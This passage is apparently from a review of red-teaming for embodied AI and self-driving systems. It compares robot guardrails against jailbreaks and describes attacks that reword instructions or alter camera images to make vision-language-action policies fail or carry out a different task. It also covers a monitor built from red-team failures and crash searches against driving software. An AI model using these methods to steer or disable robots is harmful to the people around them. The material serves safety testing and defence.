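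Yeke and colleagues used the attacks with their published settings and did not redesign them to beat either defence. RoboGuard's own developers have tested it against attacks designed with knowledge of how it works, but this study includes no such test of the reminder.

### What guardrails cost in ordinary use

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails in a household simulator where the robot's actions had consequences. They used 300 safe tasks and, with five kinds of attack, 300 harmful ones, such as starting a fire. The table shows their results with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as the planner. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained classifiers, shown here in their text-only versions. MADRA has several language models debate the request, and AgentSpec applies fixed rules. RoboSafe uses a language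 model to check each action against the situation.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks missed | Attacks ending in harm | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.9% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Request | 40.3% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | Request | 32.1% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| MADRA | Request | 47.9% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | Whole plan | 92.7% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 79.9% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
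| RoboSafe | Each action | 22.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

Every guardrail reduced harm, but RoboGuard did far worse than in its original tests. With GPT-4o as the planner, it missed 82% of attacks, and the share of attacks ending in harm fell from 47.7% to 23.9%. The change of setting is a likely reason. The original tests used a robot that mostly drives around and inspects things, and banning such a robot from certain regions prevents a lot of harm. In a kitchen, though, whether a robot starts a fire depends on which object it puts on which appliance.

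The RoboGuard figures are also not quite consistent. In the DeepSeek tests, it intervened in only 7.3% of attacks. Even if all of those attacks would otherwise have ended in harm, stopping them would have lowered the harm rate only from 41.9% to 34.6%, yet it fell to 23.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RoboGuard sending rejected plans back to the planner for a safer version, but that can explain the gap only if they counted some of the revised plans as misses.

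RoboSafe has the best defence figures in the table, but it is close to useless because it stopped safe tasks almost as often as attacks. It stopped 77% of attacks and 75% of safe tasks. With GPT-4o, it stopped 93% of attacks and 91% of safe tasks, which is about what a guardrail would achieve by blocking 92% of requests at random.

The developers' own results were more favourable. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports that one type of jailbreak succeeded only 5.22% of the time and describes the added running time as negligible. In the outside test with GPT-4o, the rate of harm was similar, averaging 5.75% over five attacks, but the robot completed 11% of safe tasks instead of 65%, and those tasks took more than four times as long.

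Attackers can exploit a robot's excessive caution by injecting words that make it stop. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) found that protective prompts made these stops less frequent, but that the robots often raised false alerts or waited instead.

Wang and colleagues found that both classifiers missed more attacks when they were also given the robot's camera image, even though harm depends on the scene. In the DeepSeek tests, Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 40% to 55% and EMBGuard's from 32% to 65%. Both also blocked fewer safe tasks, so the image seems to have made them more likely to approve tasks in general.

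The attackers in this comparison adapted to the planner but not to the guardrails, and the same is true of a test in *AuthGuard-R* (2026). *AuthGuard-R* describes a guardrail that compares each proposed action with a mission the operator has signed. This guardrail doesn't have to decide what is harmful, but an authorisation check alone cannot stop a harmful mission that the operator signed. In the test, an attacking language model revised its text after seeing the planner's last response, and it got the planner to violate the mission in 36 of 60 trials. The guardrail blocked all 36 violations, but the attacker was learning how to influence the planner and had no feedback on how to get a plan past the check.

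## Experiments on robot policies under changed wording, scenes and sensor input

A guardrail such as RoboGuard can check a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. A VLA doesn't produce a plan for a guardrail to check, so a red team has to run the model and watch what the arm does.

Most published tests run in a simulator, often with LIBERO, a set of household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. After each run, a program checks whether the objects are where the task required. Testers first measure how often the policy completes a task in standard conditions. They then keep the task the same, change one kind of input (the wording, the camera image or the objects in the scene), run the policy many more times and compare the success rates.

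A lower success rate does not show what went wrong. A robot told to put a bowl on a plate might stop halfway or put the bowl in a drawer instead, and the usual success check scores both the same. The check also ignores dangerous events, such as the arm knocking over a glass bottle, which can happen even if the bowl reaches the plate.

### Rewording the instruction

In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) automate the search for wordings that a robot cannot follow. They give GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short label for the task, and ask for instructions that a user might give but that would challenge the robot. GPT-4o writes five sets of instructions, and a program keeps the most varied set. The robot tries each instruction in a simulator. The instructions it fails to carry out go back into the prompt as examples, so the next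 round produces more like them.

Karnik and colleagues tested a policy called 3D-Diffuser on CALVIN, a benchmark with 27 tasks. It succeeded about 90% of the time with the benchmark's own instructions and 53% with the new instructions. On another benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. The researchers suspect the second drop was larger because RLBench builds its training instructions from templates, which gives a policy little experience of varied language.

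Much of the drop in success on CALVIN did not depend on the search. Success fell to about 67% when GPT-4o just rephrased the benchmark's instructions, with no feedback from the robot.

OpenVLA, a much larger policy with about 7 billion parameters, also failed more often with reworded instructions. It picked up a Coke can in 76% of runs with the benchmark's single standard instruction, but in only 31% with the first batch of alternatives written by GPT-4o. Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in which alternatives failed.

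Searches like this can get stuck on a few wordings that work. Tong, He and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*. Their attacking program scores each choice of words by how well attacks turn out when the later choices are random, which keeps the wordings varied. In tests on two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, these wordings reduced average task success from 93.33% to 5.85%. As with any targeted search, the lower figure is not the success rate a typical user would experience.

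In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) attacked VLAs with a small language model that edits their instructions by changing letters, swapping words or adding clauses. It could change at most 200 characters. They trained the attacker against one VLA, π0.5, and tested it on six VLAs with LIBERO tasks it had not seen. When the attack was meant to make the task fail, it changed 13 characters on average, and success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. For the two policies that produce intermediate reasoning before acting, success fell by 20 and 25 percentage points, so the reasoning did not protect them.

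The drop was about 9 points in the tasks that vary the objects or their positions, but in the LIBERO-Goal tasks success fell from 100% to 51.1%. Wu and colleagues say these tasks need more planning. A simpler explanation is that the LIBERO-Goal tasks all share one scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. In other parts of LIBERO, a policy can often guess the task from the picture. When Zhang and colleagues gave blank instructions to a policy that normally completed 94% of its tasks, it still completed 47%.

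Wu and colleagues used three test tasks from each of LIBERO's four groups and ran each task five times per policy. With 15 runs per group, one extra failure changes a policy's score for that group by almost 7 points, so the results for individual policies are imprecise.

### Whether the new instruction asks for the same task

A drop in success shows a weakness in the robot only if the new instruction still describes the original task. Karnik and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's prompt to ensure this, and it did not always work. One of their lowest-scoring instructions was to find the drawer and open it fully. The program scored the robot on pushing an object into the drawer, so a robot that did exactly as told would have failed.

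The Coke can test has a similar problem. Karnik and colleagues list seven instructions that OpenVLA failed to follow. Three of them ask it to grip, grasp or reach for the can but not to lift it, while the success check required picking the can up. Some of the 69% may therefore have been reasonable responses to incomplete requests, though this does not explain every failure, because OpenVLA succeeded with another instruction that mentioned only grasping.

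Limiting the size of an edit does not solve this, because changing "left" to "right" takes only a few characters and reverses the task. Wu and colleagues penalised their attacker for the number of edits and changed characters, but not for changing the meaning.

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) deliberately included edits that can change an instruction's meaning, such as replacing "red" with "blue" or adding "not". With the negation edits, OpenVLA failed the original task 52% of the time on average, and the study counts these failures as successful attacks. But if an edit tells the robot not to do something, failing to do it is correct. Some of the other 48% of runs, in which the robot did the original task anyway, would be more worrying.

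*VLA-RISK*, a benchmark with 296 scenarios and 3,784 runs, tests this more directly with impossible instructions, such as moving a drawer upwards. The robot should notice the problem and not act. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA normally succeeded 82% of the time, and still carried out the original task in 71% of runs when the instruction contained a spatial contradiction. The benchmark reports this as an attack success rate of 86.6%, which is 71 divided by 82. But for attacks on images, the rate measures how much task success falls.

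The benchmark's average rates are 64% for attacks on instructions and 39% for attacks on images, and *VLA-RISK* concludes that attacks on instructions do more damage. The rates can't support that conclusion, because a robot that carries on with its original task raises the instruction rate and lowers the image rate. A policy that ignored its instructions would look robust in a test with reworded instructions and do very badly in a test with impossible ones.

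### Whether people would say it, and what a low score means in use

Some of the reworded instructions are ordinary English, such as Karnik and colleagues' example of asking a robot to pick up the blue cube from the surface. Others are unlikely in a real home, such as an instruction to find a light source and "suppress its glow". GPT-4o was prompted to write instructions similar to what users would say, but the instructions were not collected from users.

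Even so, the results show that the original benchmark scores overstated what the policies could do. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time with familiar wording but only 67% with simple rephrasing has not learned the task very generally. Training data is one likely cause. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues examined several widely used robot training datasets and found that many rely on highly repetitive instructions. A home robot trained only on such data would probably fail often when its owner phrased a request in a new way.

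Estimating how often a robot fails would require a random sample of requests from the people who will use it. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for a wider range of difficult instructions. This helps to find more failure modes but doesn't make the sample representative.

In a system like Gemini Robotics 2, where a reasoning model directs the VLA, the reasoning model might rephrase an owner's odd wording as a command the VLA can follow. Owners can also learn which phrases work, although Karnik and colleagues object that owners have no way to predict which ones will fail.

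A robot can also fail its task without doing anything dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tried blank, scrambled, reversed and unrelated instructions in ordinary LIBERO scenes. Average task success fell from 94% to 44%, while the rate of dangerous events rose tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%. Most of the failures were therefore harmless. However, the scenes contained few dangerous objects, which limited the harm a robot could do.

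Karnik and colleagues show two runs in which harmless-sounding instructions led a robot to knock objects off a table. They don't report how often this happens, so the two runs show only that it can happen.

Wu and colleagues counted what they call constraint violations, which include collisions, excessive force and unusually large movements. Their attacks raised the average from 618 to 823 per run. But normal runs lasted about 184 steps, so they averaged more than three violations per step even without an attack. Because the count is that high in successful, undisturbed runs, it is a poor measure of danger. A robot that keeps trying after a failure also has more time to accumulate violations.

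### When the robot does something else

Few of these studies check whether a robot that failed its task did a different one instead. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the attack aims to make the robot do a different task. The attacker chooses another task that is possible in the same scene and can change only the text that the robot receives before it starts. The attack succeeds only if, at the end of the run, the robot has reached the attacker's goal and not the original one.

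The altered instruction may not state the attacker's task outright, because a robot that obeyed would only be following instructions. The study also records whether someone could still read the altered instruction as the original request. These rules make the test much stricter than counting failures. A robot that freezes, or that wanders around and drops the bowl on the floor, does not count as redirected.

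Which defence makes sense depends on whether the robot stops when confused or goes ahead with the wrong task. Stopping is roughly what a safety engineer would want, though the robot may still need better language training. If it goes ahead, its owner sees no sign of a problem until the task is finished.

### Changing what the camera sees

An attacker can also change the image instead of the instruction. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* with adversarial patterns, which are patches of colour that a program generates to mislead a particular network. If the program has the network's weights, it can calculate how changing the patch would alter the robot's next movement and adjust the patch accordingly.

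They designed three such attacks. Two push the robot's movements away from normal, so it mostly fails to do the task. The third steers the robot towards a movement the attacker has chosen. This gives the attacker more control, but does not necessarily make the robot complete a different task.

Yan and colleagues note that the main attacks depend on full access to the model. Such access is realistic for OpenVLA, whose weights are public, but less so for a company's private model. But the supplement to the 2025 study includes attacks on other VLAs without such access, so keeping the weights secret may not be enough to prevent attacks.

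*VLA-RISK* uses a simpler method of putting misleading words in the picture. A label might call a cup a bottle or say "left" on the right-hand side of the scene. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 82% to 39% with misleading directions and from 72.5% to 31% with false object names. When the robot still finished the task, it took about 21 more steps on average. The instructions stayed the same in these runs, so ambiguous requests did not cause the failures.

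Cameras also produce bad images without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that blur and heavy compression reduced the success rate from 94% to between 74% and 80%, while covering parts of the image with black rectangles reduced it to 31%. Dangerous events stayed below 4% in all of these tests. Other researchers interfere with the sensors themselves. Majumdar and colleagues use runs in familiar conditions to try to predict the effect of unfamiliar ones.

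### Objects that make an ordinary task dangerous

RedVLA, the method from Zhang and colleagues that adds one object to an otherwise ordinary scene, searches for danger directly. The hazards fall into four categories:

- **Damage to property**, such as knocking over a wine bottle.
- **Misuse of a dangerous item**, such as picking up a knife instead of a bowl.
- **Damage to the robot**, such as pressing against a cabinet with more than 100 newtons of force.
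- **Harm to the surroundings**, such as putting a book on a lit stove.

Some events count as soon as they happen, while others count only if they happen repeatedly or in a certain order, as when the robot turns on a stove and then puts a bottle on it. Combining the categories with these timing rules gave 135 scenarios in ten groups.

In the first of two stages, the testers record an ordinary run and identify where the gripper travels, closes and repeatedly moves up and down. Human annotators place the object in one of these areas and check that a policy can trigger the hazard. In the second stage, the ten-round search moves the object towards the robot's path or the place where it grasps.

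The table shows how the runs ended for six policies, as percentages.

| Policy | Dangerous event, task done | Dangerous event, task not done | No dangerous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 36.1 | 28.8 | 35.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 46.8 | 43.7 | 9.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 49.9 | 40.1 | 10.1 |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 48.1 | 43.6 | 8.4 |
| π0 | 57.6 | 35.6 | 6.8 |
| π0.5 | 63.6 | 31.9 | 4.6 |

In nearly two-thirds of its runs, π0.5 finished the task and also did something dangerous. A benchmark that checks only whether the task was completed would have recorded these runs as successes. The robots rarely ignored the task altogether, and in most of the failed runs they had at least touched an object involved in it.

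Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable policies tend to be more vulnerable, since the rate of dangerous events rises from 65% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. Most of that gap comes from giving each of the ten groups of scenarios equal weight, although one group has 35 scenarios and several have only three. If every scenario counts equally, the rates are about 87% and 96%. OpenVLA has a much lower rate than the other policies mainly in 14 scenarios that require a sequence of actions, and it may not get far enough through the sequence to cause the harm.

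The rates also depend on giving the search several attempts. Zhang and colleagues reran π0.5 in the scenes that had caused a dangerous event with it. A single run produced the event 59.3% of the time, and at least one of five runs produced it 87.7% of the time. Before the second stage moved anything, a single run already produced it 57.0% of the time. So for this policy, much of the rise to 95.5% seems to come from repeated attempts, and relatively little from finding a better place for the object.

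A rate of 59% is still very high for a robot near a knife, but it applies to scenes in which people put the knife where the gripper was going to close. How often a robot would encounter such a scene in a kitchen is unknown. A careful person would often move the knife before reaching for the bowl, but the policies showed little ability to adjust their actions when a hazard was in the way.

Some scenes don't give the policy a fair chance to do better. In one type of hazard, testers move the target object progressively out of the robot's reach, so that the arm strains to reach it. The safe response is to give up, but a policy trained only to complete tasks may never have seen a demonstration of giving up. In another group of scenes, involving drinks and mugs on a hot stove, none of the six policies completed the task in any run. These scenes can still reveal dangerous behaviour, but to train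 a robot on them, someone would have to decide what it should do instead.

### A monitor built from the red team's data

Zhang and colleagues also used the failures to build a guardrail, SimpleVLA-Guard. At each step, it reads part of the policy's internal activity (the numbers the network computes on the way to an action) and estimates how likely the run is to become dangerous. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the robot stops. The guardrail does not read a written plan or look for a knife in the image.

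The researchers trained the monitor for π0 on data from 400 safe and 400 dangerous runs, holding back two of the ten tasks for testing. Half of the safe runs included an added object that the robot had handled without trouble. Without these runs, the monitor could have learned to stop the robot whenever it detected something unusual on the table.

| | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
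| Dangerous events without the monitor | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Dangerous events with the monitor | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success on ordinary tasks | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

This is direct evidence that red-team data can make a simulated robot safer. The monitor removed about two-thirds of the dangerous events on familiar tasks and about half on held-out ones, without changing the policy's weights. It also made the robot less useful, and this loss was more than twice as large on the held-out tasks. Both held-out figures are uncertain because there were only two such tasks.

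The held-out tasks are also a limited test of whether the monitor would detect new dangers, because their hazards came from the same library of objects and were placed by the same method. A spilled liquid or a child's hand could produce different internal activity, which the monitor might give a low score. The robot also has to stop early enough, such as before it grasps a knife. If it stops after putting a bottle on a lit stove, the bottle stays there.

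## Searching driving simulators for crashes

A red team testing a driving system has to choose what other road users do at every moment, whereas the objects in a simulated kitchen mostly stay still while a robot arm works. If a pedestrian can speed up, slow down or carry on at each of 100 time steps, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible walks, far too many to try. Researchers mostly either train an adversary to control the pedestrian or mutate whole traffic scenarios and keep the dangerous ones.

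### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to cause the most likely crash. The method comes from aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe using it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. They reported their results to the developers.

These searches look for the most likely crash, which favours crashes that need the least unusual behaviour from other road users. They do this because other road users can always cause a crash, for example when an oncoming driver swerves across the road at the last moment.

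The method treats the simulation as a Markov decision process. In such a process, a decision-maker repeatedly sees the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Here the decision-maker is the adversary, and the car under test is part of the world it acts on. One run goes as follows:

1. The simulator returns everything to its starting position.
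2. The adversary chooses the disturbances for the next step, such as how a pedestrian accelerates and how wrong the car's sensors are.
3. The car responds to what it senses, and the simulator moves everyone forward one step.
4. The simulator reports how likely the disturbances were and whether a crash occurred.
5. The adversary receives its reward and chooses again, until there is a crash or time runs out.

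Over many runs, a learning program called the adversary finds sequences of disturbances that earn a high reward. It controls everything that would otherwise be random, so engineers can reproduce a crash exactly by replaying the disturbances.

Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which runs two systems in parallel and looks for the most likely scenario in which one fails and the other does not. Engineers can use it to search for failures that an update has introduced, which random tests would rarely reveal.

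### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the method on a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car followed a simple formula that treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to keep a safe distance from and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. The researchers knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would exploit it.

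At each step the adversary chose six numbers for each pedestrian: two accelerations, and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Its reward was

- R = 0 for a crash,
- R = −10,000 − 1,000 · d if time ran out without a crash,
- R = −log(1 + M) at every other step.

Here d is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, so the penalty is smaller for a near miss than for a wide one. M, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the disturbances are from what the researchers expected, in standard deviations. They expected pedestrians to hold their course and sensors to be accurate, so a step like that carries no penalty. The penalty is 0.69 for a disturbance of one standard deviation and 1.39 for one of three. The penalty for not causing a crash is so much larger that the adversary has to cause one first, and can then improve its reward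 only by bringing the disturbances closer to what the researchers expected.

The formula only approximates probability. Ten steps with deviations of 0.1 standard deviations each receive a total penalty of 0.95, while a single deviation of one standard deviation receives a penalty of 0.69. The ten small deviations are more probable under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, so the formula can penalize many slight movements more than a less probable abrupt one.

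Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching record of the choices it has tried, and deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make the choices. The table compares how many simulation steps each search program used and the total reward of the crash it found. A total closer to zero means a more likely crash.

| Starting position | Tree search: steps | Tree search: reward | Neural network: steps | Neural network: reward | Who was to blame |
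|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 | Pedestrian |

In all three cases, the network found crashes that were more likely to happen than those found by tree search. Koren and colleagues write that the network needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but in the second case it needed 43%. They also calculated the step counts for tree search by multiplying the average for one run by 100, to allow for repeated runs.

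The second case was the useful one. Its reward of −1.7 means that the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. They walked across the road, and the car hit them because it had not been monitoring the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car monitor the area beyond the edge of the road. In the other two cases, a pedestrian turned towards the car, which did not show its designers what to improve.

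### Unavoidable crashes and repeated crashes

The reward was the same for any collision, so it did not steer the adversary toward collisions that the car could have avoided. The adversary also tended to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) changed the reward to address both problems in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*.

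For the unavoidable crashes they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. When one car follows another, RSS requires a distance of at least

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v₂²/(2b_max).

The rear car travels at speed v₁ and the front car at v₂. During the response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It must then brake at b_min or harder, and the front car can brake at up to b_max. With the researchers' settings, which include a response time of zero, a car travelling at 11 metres per second needs about 9 metres to stop for a stationary object. Under RSS, a car is driving improperly if it gets too close and doesn't brake hard enough.

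Under the new reward, a crash counted only if the share of improper steps, f, exceeded a chosen threshold. A run without such a crash received −α − β · f, where α and β are constants. As printed, this formula penalizes the adversary more when the car drives worse. This is the opposite of what the accompanying explanation describes, so the minus sign before β may be a misprint.

Corso and colleagues sampled 1,000 runs from an adversary trained with each reward. The old reward mostly produced crashes that were not the car's fault, such as a pedestrian walking into its side as it passed. With the new reward, the car drove improperly at some point before every crash, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors kept it from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead.

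To get more variety, they gave the adversary extra reward for crashes whose paths were far from those of crashes it had already found. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, and counted coming within half a metre as a failure. The old and new rewards each produced 25 failures. All of the failures under the old reward involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. Under the new reward, a car braked too little for a pedestrian in four failures, and one car followed another too closely in six. A pedestrian still caused the other 15, because this test didn't include the RSS rule.

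Distance between paths is also an imperfect measure of variety, since two very different paths can expose the same weakness. Newer studies classify the crashes instead. For instance, *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines 968 possible types of collision and counts how many of them a search finds. But a collision's type doesn't identify its cause, so this count can also differ from the number of weaknesses found.

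### Fuzzing Apollo

Fuzzing is an older software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. For a driving system, the input is a traffic scenario.

*AV-FUZZER* (Li et al.) fuzzed Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo uses separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will go, plan a path and control the car, rather than a single end-to-end model.

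AV-Fuzzer begins with random scenarios, each a timed list of manoeuvres for the other vehicles, such as changing lanes or slowing to 20 miles per hour. It runs each scenario and records the lowest value of

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is how far the ego vehicle can travel before it hits something and d_stop is how far it would travel while braking comfortably to a stop. A low δ means danger. The program favours the more dangerous scenarios, swaps vehicles between them, changes some manoeuvres at random and runs the results. When it finds a near miss, it spends time on small variations of that scenario. If scores stop improving, it generates 1,000 random scenarios and restarts from those least like the ones it has already tried.

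AV-Fuzzer found 13 safety violations in ten hours on a simulated motorway and ten in a simulated city. Adaptive stress testing found five in the same time, and random fuzzing found one. Li and colleagues sorted AV-Fuzzer's 13 violations into five types.

| What happened | Cause, according to Li and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A fast car overtook Apollo and cut in | Apollo did not anticipate the cut-in and slow down |
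| Apollo tried to overtake two slow cars and hit one | The planner kept to its original path after the cars sped up |
| A slow car drifted into Apollo's lane | Apollo predicted that the car was stationary when it was moving at 4.56 m/s; in another case, the prediction was right but the planner began to overtake across the car's path |
| The car ahead hit a stationary car and stopped dead | Apollo began braking 7.3 metres away, but needed 8.75 |
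| Apollo came up behind two cars driving side by side | The perception module detected one car, in the next lane |

These explanations point to modules but not lines of code. Li and colleagues worked them out from the vehicles' movements and from what Apollo had detected, predicted and planned.

When the search was extended to 200 hours, AV-Fuzzer found 46 more violations, all of the same five types. In the full 200 hours, adaptive stress testing found only two of the types and random fuzzing only one. The lack of new types suggests that AV-Fuzzer had little left to find on these two roads by changing what other vehicles did. Apollo may have had many other weaknesses with pedestrians, bad weather or other road layouts.

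The comparison puts adaptive stress testing at a disadvantage. Each simulated drive took 3.6 minutes, so ten hours allowed about 167 drives. In the crosswalk tests, the neural network used 800,000 steps, or about 8,000 runs of 100 steps, on a much simpler problem. Li and colleagues also used a version of adaptive stress testing without the 2019 reward for variety. The results are good evidence that fuzzing works better in a slow, detailed simulator, but they don't show which method is better when runs are fast.

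### Deciding who caused the crash

Li and colleagues reviewed all the violations they found and judged that Apollo could have avoided them. That judgment is debatable for the pile-up. The RSS formula assumes that the car in front cannot stop faster than its brakes allow, but here that car hit something and stopped almost instantly. A car that kept the RSS distance might have crashed too.

According to *DynNPC* (2024), earlier tools reported many violations that other vehicles caused by driving unreasonably, such as by rear-ending a stopped ego vehicle. *AuthSim* (2025) calls such tests meaningless because they give engineers nothing to improve.

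Some researchers assign fault with simple rules. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a car is at fault if it hits a stationary vehicle, but usually not if it is hit from behind. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts against the car, even if a pedestrian walks into its side as it passes. Corso and colleagues, by contrast, changed their reward to get rid of such cases.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, replay the crash with the other vehicle's path fixed and the system under test replaced by a model of a careful and competent driver. This standard comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. If the careful driver avoids the collision, they attribute the original crash to the system. This is a practical way to test whether a failure was solvable, using the careful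 driver as a proxy for the best available behaviour.

By this measure, the driving system was responsible for 88.7% of the crashes from the paper's own generator, CARS. The figures for three other generators were 44.8%, 21.1% and 7.3%, so a red team using the last one would have had to discard more than 90% of the crashes it produced.

Implausible driving probably explains much of the difference. The adversary vehicle in the other three broke limits on acceleration, jerk or cornering in 13% to 73% of time steps, compared with 0.04% for CARS. The training reward that Xiao and colleagues describe has no separate term for fault, so CARS's high share seems to come mainly from the adversary approaching more smoothly, which leaves a careful driver time to brake.

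The share of crashes judged to be the system's fault also depends on the model of a careful driver used for comparison. With two other models, the share for CARS was 79.7% and 97.1%, and the system was at fault under all three models in 73.8% of crashes. All the replays let the driver brake but not steer off the original path, so they can miss crashes that a swerve would have prevented. This matters most on roundabouts, where the main measure fell to 57.5%. The tests included no pedestrians or cyclists, and the system under test was a research planner, not Apollo.

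*Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) tested Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, using scenarios built from written descriptions and photographs as starting points for two existing fuzzers. In ten six-hour runs per system, the researchers found 391 crashes and traffic violations with Apollo and 416 with Autoware. After manual review, they judged that Apollo was responsible for 82.9% of its failures and Autoware for 86.5%. For four simpler systems, the figures were between 80% and 88%.

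Most of the failures that weren't Autoware's fault involved other road users behaving abnormally. In the rest, the fuzzer had put someone in an absurd place, for example by making a pedestrian suddenly appear on a motorway. These shares are far higher than those for the three older generators in the CARS comparison, but the studies used different systems and different standards of fault. Many of the 391 individual failures may also share a cause.

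### From 520 failures to 15 causes

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) went further and looked for the causes in the code. They first read the code of Apollo 7.0's planning module to find out which situations it handles separately and how it switches between them. They then tested the module with a fuzzer, which ran 20,635 test cases and found 520 hazardous behaviours. They reduced these to 156 distinct cases and traced them by hand to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

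At least 407 of the 520 were cases where the car got stuck or failed to complete its trip or an emergency manoeuvre, rather than crashes. Some of those are still dangerous, including 54 failures to make an emergency stop.

One cause was that Apollo would change lanes only if the lane centres were at most 3.8 metres apart, and two on the test map were 3.88 metres apart. The car could not reach its destination lane and stopped near the junction without giving the driver a reason. In another case, Apollo planned a new route just after the car's front end had crossed the line at a stop sign. It then no longer recognised that the car was at a stop sign, so it never removed the virtual wall it had placed there to make the car stop.

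Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes themselves. Those four accounted for 186 of the 520 hazardous behaviours. The failures disappeared after the patches, and the researchers saw no apparent side effects in later tests, though they don't say how extensive those tests were.

They chose to fix causes that needed only small, targeted changes. They left the two causes that led only to collisions, one with a car cutting in and the other with a stopped car. In the stopped-car case, the part of the planner that smooths the ride had prevented full braking. Changing it could cause failures in situations Apollo already handles well. Engineers have the same worry about retraining a neural network.

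The paper does not mention Baidu confirming or fixing any of the problems. It shows that outsiders can trace many simulated failures to a few causes and fix some of them, but it does not show whether Apollo became safer for anyone who uses it.

### Realistic images for end-to-end models

AV-Fuzzer changes traffic in a simulator whose images look like those of a video game. Many end-to-end models learn from photographs of real streets, so they may do badly in such a simulator only because it looks unfamiliar. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, December 2025) describes a platform that turns simulated traffic into realistic camera images.

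The simulator replays a recording of real traffic. An image generator uses the positions of the vehicles and lane markings to draw what the car's cameras would see. The test is closed-loop because the driving model plans a path from these images, the simulator moves the car along it, and the generator draws the next view.

The platform runs each piece of traffic twice. In the first run, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the platform records where the model drives. A prediction program trained on real traffic then suggests 32 paths for one nearby vehicle, and the platform scores each as

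score = p · c^w · e^(−kJ).

Here p is the program's estimate of how likely the path is, c is higher when the path would hit the ego vehicle sooner, and J measures the path's jerkiness. The constants w and k set how much collisions and smoothness affect the score. In the second run, the vehicle follows the path with the highest score.

Geng and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, the two networks from the Bench2Drive tests, on 500 pieces of traffic.

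| Model | Traffic | Segments completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Recorded | 86.7% | 0.683 |
| UniAD | Adversarial | 39.8% | 0.356 |
| VAD | Recorded | 80.6% | 0.615 |
| VAD | Adversarial | 40.8% | 0.340 |

The images are still a weak point. UniAD's object detection score fell from 37.9 on real photographs to 18.5 on generated images. Geng and colleagues describe the gap as minimal on most perception measures and attribute the failures to the other vehicle, not to image quality. Poor images alone cannot explain the drop between the two runs, because both used generated images. But they may have made the drop larger, since a car that detects objects half as well may cope in calm traffic and fail when another vehicle cuts in.

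The platform also doesn't check whether a careful driver could have avoided the collisions. It favors plausible paths, which should exclude some of the worst cases, but also paths that lead to an early collision. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from crashes that no model could have prevented.

### Tracing a crash to a weakness

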